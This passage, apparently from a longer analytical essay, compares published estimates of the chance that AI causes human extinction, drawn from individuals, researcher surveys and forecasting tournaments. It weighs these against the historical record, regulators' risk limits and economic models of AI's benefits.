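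The best-known high estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. TIME reported in 2023 that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99 percent. He told a New York Times reporter 99.5 percent when they first met, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Neither estimate specifies a time period. In 2025 Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the chance at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, though he campaigns to change them. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) repeats his figure from The Times.

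Business Insider reported that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told a podcaster there was a 99.9 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years. Axios has since given his figure as 99.99 percent. The second figure makes humanity's chance of survival ten times smaller, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and said of the risk, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at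 about 50 percent without giving a time span, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Several well-known estimates are lower or less specific. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

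Even one person's estimate can vary with the source. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list Hinton's estimate as about 50 percent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, it matters little whether his own guess falls just above or just below the 12 percent bound.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid giving the most attention to people with striking opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. In one version of the question about extinction, which had no time limit, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

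The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so the median alone is a poor summary of the researchers' views. Changing the question's wording made less difference, since one of the survey's four versions had a median of 10 percent and the others had 5 percent, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains.

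These figures are for extinction *or* disempowerment, so the same people's estimates for extinction alone should be lower. The figures are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, which a researcher could hold whether their p(doom) was 2 percent or 60 percent.

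Kauk put the 2023 question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agreed much more closely than human researchers did, but they were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, probably including the published surveys. Kauk does not regard their answers as independent judgements, and they are better treated as a reflection of the human debate.

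### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the chance that AI causes extinction.

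| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 4 percent figure is close to the experts' median for 2100 and about ten times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. To get 0.38 percent from Davidson's formula after 24 technologies without an extinction, someone would have to start with a chance of about 1 in 240 for the first technology, instead of 1 in 2.

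Part of the tenfold gap comes from what the forecasters were asked. A forecast for 2100 made in 2022 allows for the possibility that nobody builds very advanced AI by then, and it excludes any later risk. In a follow-up survey, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much as that would, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median then rose to 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while the experts gave 6 and 7 percent. Under that assumption, and over the longer period, even the sceptical superforecasters came close to 4 percent.

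Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

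This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to trust them less about how dangerous it will be. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, and participants who did better on them were no more or less worried about extinction. Correcting only for the speed of AI would also not raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk very much, because they still put it at 1 percent by 2100 when asked to assume that powerful AI would arrive. They might give a higher answer today, having seen how wrong they were about the mathematics.

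The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. The 20 percent of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median probability of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100, well below the median of 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. Hadshar suggests one innocent explanation, that superforecasters are a small community and already knew each other's views.

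In a more recent survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For 2030 alone, the medians were 0.08 and 1 percent.

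Extinction would require a far worse disaster than the one these experts considered. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, a quarter of their 12 percent median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its figures for extinction would be about 0.5 and 2.5 percent, but this is a rough guess because the panel is a different group of people.

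Growiec and Prettner report that the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in February 2025 was a 9 percent chance that humans would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. They relay a warning that the site's forecasts probably lean towards optimism, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival will not be alive to be penalized.

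More discussion does not necessarily lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts.

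### Which estimates conflict with the bound

Suppose AI has the same risk as the average technology on the list. An estimate of AI's risk then also applies to the other 24, and the last column below gives the chance that none of those 24 would have caused extinction if the estimate is right. An estimate conflicts with the bound if this chance is under 5 percent.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Time span | Chance given | Chance of 24 clean trials |
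|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Extinction | None | 99% | Practically zero |
| Soares, 2025 | Extinction, on current trends | None | At least 95% | Practically zero |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% | Practically zero |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% | 6 in 100 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 16.2% | 1.4% |
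| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% | Below 8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 29% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 3% | 48% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 0.38% | 91% |

Estimates of 50 or 95 percent clearly conflict with the bound, but an estimate of 10 percent is consistent with it, so the record gives no grounds for calling Hubinger's figure absurd. His figure is only a minimum for the whole trial, though, because he said more than 10 percent and covered only ten years. If he thinks substantial danger will remain after the first decade, his estimate for the whole trial could easily be above the bound.

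The median estimate in the survey of researchers fits the historical record comfortably, but the mean does not. Anyone who cites the survey for or against the historical argument should say which of the two they are using.

These figures would not trouble Yudkowsky and Soares, because their estimates conflict with the figures only if AI is like the other technologies on the list, such as steam engines, and they do not think it is.

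The record is only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent over the experts' 3 percent, because a record with no extinction is less than twice as likely at the lower figure as at the higher one.

### Risks that societies accept

A 4 percent chance of extinction is far below Yudkowsky's 99 percent but far above the risks that governments allow. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". This is certainly true of planes and reactors but less true of drugs, since patients with a fatal disease often accept treatments that might kill them. A similar argument appears in the economics of AI.

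In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear power. One is that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. This works out at about 1 in 2 million per person per year for deaths soon after an accident. The commission also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe damage to the core, which may not kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, destroyed much of a reactor core but caused no immediate deaths.

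Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out more general limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between that level and the limit, companies have to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

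All of these are risks per year, so to compare them with the risk from AI, the table spreads that risk over some number of years, assuming it is the same each year. If extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk of extinction.

| Risk | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 10 percent, over ten years | 1 in 95 |
| 1 in 26, over ten years | 1 in 260 |
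| 1 in 26, from now to 2100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| British limit for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters' 0.38 percent, from 2022 to 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Upper bound on natural extinction | 1 in 87,000 |
| British level for a broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million |
| US goal for deaths soon after a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million |

A total risk of 1 in 26 would have to be spread over about 390 years to meet the British limit for the public. Only the superforecasters' estimate is below that limit, and it is still about 50 times the level that the Health and Safety Executive considers broadly acceptable.

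The natural extinction rate is a different kind of standard, because nobody chose it, and its size does not show that people would agree to add an equal risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of *Homo sapiens* to derive a bound of 1 in 87,000 per year on the risk from dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the 4 percent risk falls within one decade, the annual risk is about 340 times that bound. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought the true natural rate was lower than the bound. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes unrelated to human activity at 0.0043 percent, about a ninetieth of their figure for AI.

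Limits on a person's yearly risk also don't account for the main feature of extinction, that everyone dies at once. Regulators treat large accidents more strictly. The Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any one site. If the allowed frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all 8.3 billion people could happen no more than once in 830 billion years. The natural risk of extinction alone is probably hundreds of thousands of times greater than that limit, so the rule plainly was not made for extinction. But it is hard to see why the limit should be weaker for an accident that kills everyone than for one that kills 50 people.

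A reactor also differs from AI in how its risk is estimated. Engineers show that a reactor meets its safety goal by studying its pumps, valves and backup power, and combining their failure rates. They could not show this by counting reactors that have not yet melted down, and the record of technologies provides only a similar count of technologies that have not yet caused extinction.

### Expected deaths

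The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1 in 26 chance that all of them die gives an expected 320 million deaths, roughly the number of people who die of all causes in five years. Those expected deaths equal 3.8 percent of humanity, more than the 3.1 percent killed in the Second World War.

The figure of 320 million expected deaths is an average weighted by probability, with a 25 in 26 chance that no one dies and a 1 in 26 chance that everyone does. This average lets us compare a small chance of a huge loss with an ordinary disaster in the same units. It also shows how much would remain at stake even if the uniform prior is far too pessimistic. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the expected number is still about 32 million.

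It would be wrong to do the same with the upper bound and report almost a billion expected deaths, because the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

The 320 million figure counts only people alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Anyone who agrees with him will think that 320 million greatly understates the loss, while people who care mainly about those already alive will find it about right.

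### How much risk the benefits might justify

None of the safety standards takes into account what people would get in return for the risk of extinction. If AI cured most diseases and made everyone many times richer, some risk might be worth taking. The economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep its gains, but the growth then ends along with the risk. Jones also assumes, from studies of what people will pay for safety, that a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption.

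Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because a 10 percent gain in consumption has to outweigh a 1 percent chance of losing everything. This ratio starts at six, so people should begin using AI. The ratio rises as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

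How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling is worth much less than the last, and there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
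|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Changing one assumption, about how much money is worth to people who are already rich, lowers the accepted risk from one in three to one in 40. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people should stop at a ratio of five. They have already passed that ratio, so they should not use AI at all.

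The figure in the middle row is close to 4 percent only by coincidence, since it comes from how people value consumption and safety, not from the history of technology.

Under the same assumptions, suppose people face a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone or makes everyone permanently richer. The table shows how rich they would have to become for the gamble to be worth taking.

| Chance of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
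|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2% richer | 2% richer | 2% richer |
| 3.8% | 27% richer | 32% richer | 39% richer |
| 10% | 1.9 times as rich | 3 times as rich | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.5 times as rich | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 400 times as rich | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

At 3.8 percent, the required gain is modest. Many people expect a much larger gain from AI, so on these assumptions someone who believes the 4 percent figure could reasonably want to go ahead. At Hubinger's 10 percent the decision depends on γ, and at 20 percent only someone with a γ close to 1 would accept the risk.

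Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. A person's hundredth pair of shoes adds little to their life, but an extra year of good health may be worth nearly as much as the year before it. Charles Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. In an extreme case, if AI doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, people who valued each year equally would break even at a 50 percent chance of immediate death. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a dangerous operation for the same reason.

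Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion. They model an AI that takes over most decisions from people, and compare good and bad outcomes as judged by a planner who wants the best for humanity. With a realistic dislike of risk, this planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to build such an AI unless that chance could be brought to zero. The result reverses only if extra consumption can improve life without limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

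In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones also argues for spending much more on reducing the risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of around 0.3 percent. Jones calculates that spending at least 1 percent of output every year to make AI safer can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Believing that AI's benefits are worth some risk is therefore not a reason to oppose reducing that risk.

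The gamble also leaves out the option of waiting. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes 27 to 39 percent richer in 12 to 17 years without dangerous AI. If a delay of that length gave researchers time to make AI safer, people might get most of the benefits at a much lower risk. But if AI could have cured fatal diseases sooner, some people would die of them during the delay, which would be a serious loss.

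Consent is harder to model. Charles Jones and the planner in Growiec and Prettner's paper both decide on behalf of a typical person, but people differ in how much they have to gain. A 70-year-old with cancer might accept a 10 percent risk for the chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might refuse 1 percent. A patient who chooses a risky operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI decides for everyone, including billions of people who may never use its products.
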